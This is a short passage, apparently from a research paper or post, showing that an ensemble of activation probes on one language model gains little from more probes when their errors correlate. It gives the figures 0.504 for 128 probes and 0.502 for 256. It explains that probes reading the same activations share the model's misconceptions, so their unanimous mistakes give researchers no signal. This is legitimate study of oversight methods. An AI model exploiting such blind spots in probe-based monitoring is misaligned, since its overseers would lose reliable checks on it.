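ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

of its original value. With a correlation of 0.5, this fraction is 0.504 for 128 probes and 0.502 for 256, so doubling the number of probes makes almost no difference. All the probes read the same model's activations, so many of them are likely to repeat its misconceptions. Labels on a few questions where the probes disagree would help to choose between them, but where they all agree on the same mistake, there is no disagreement to show a researcher which question to check.
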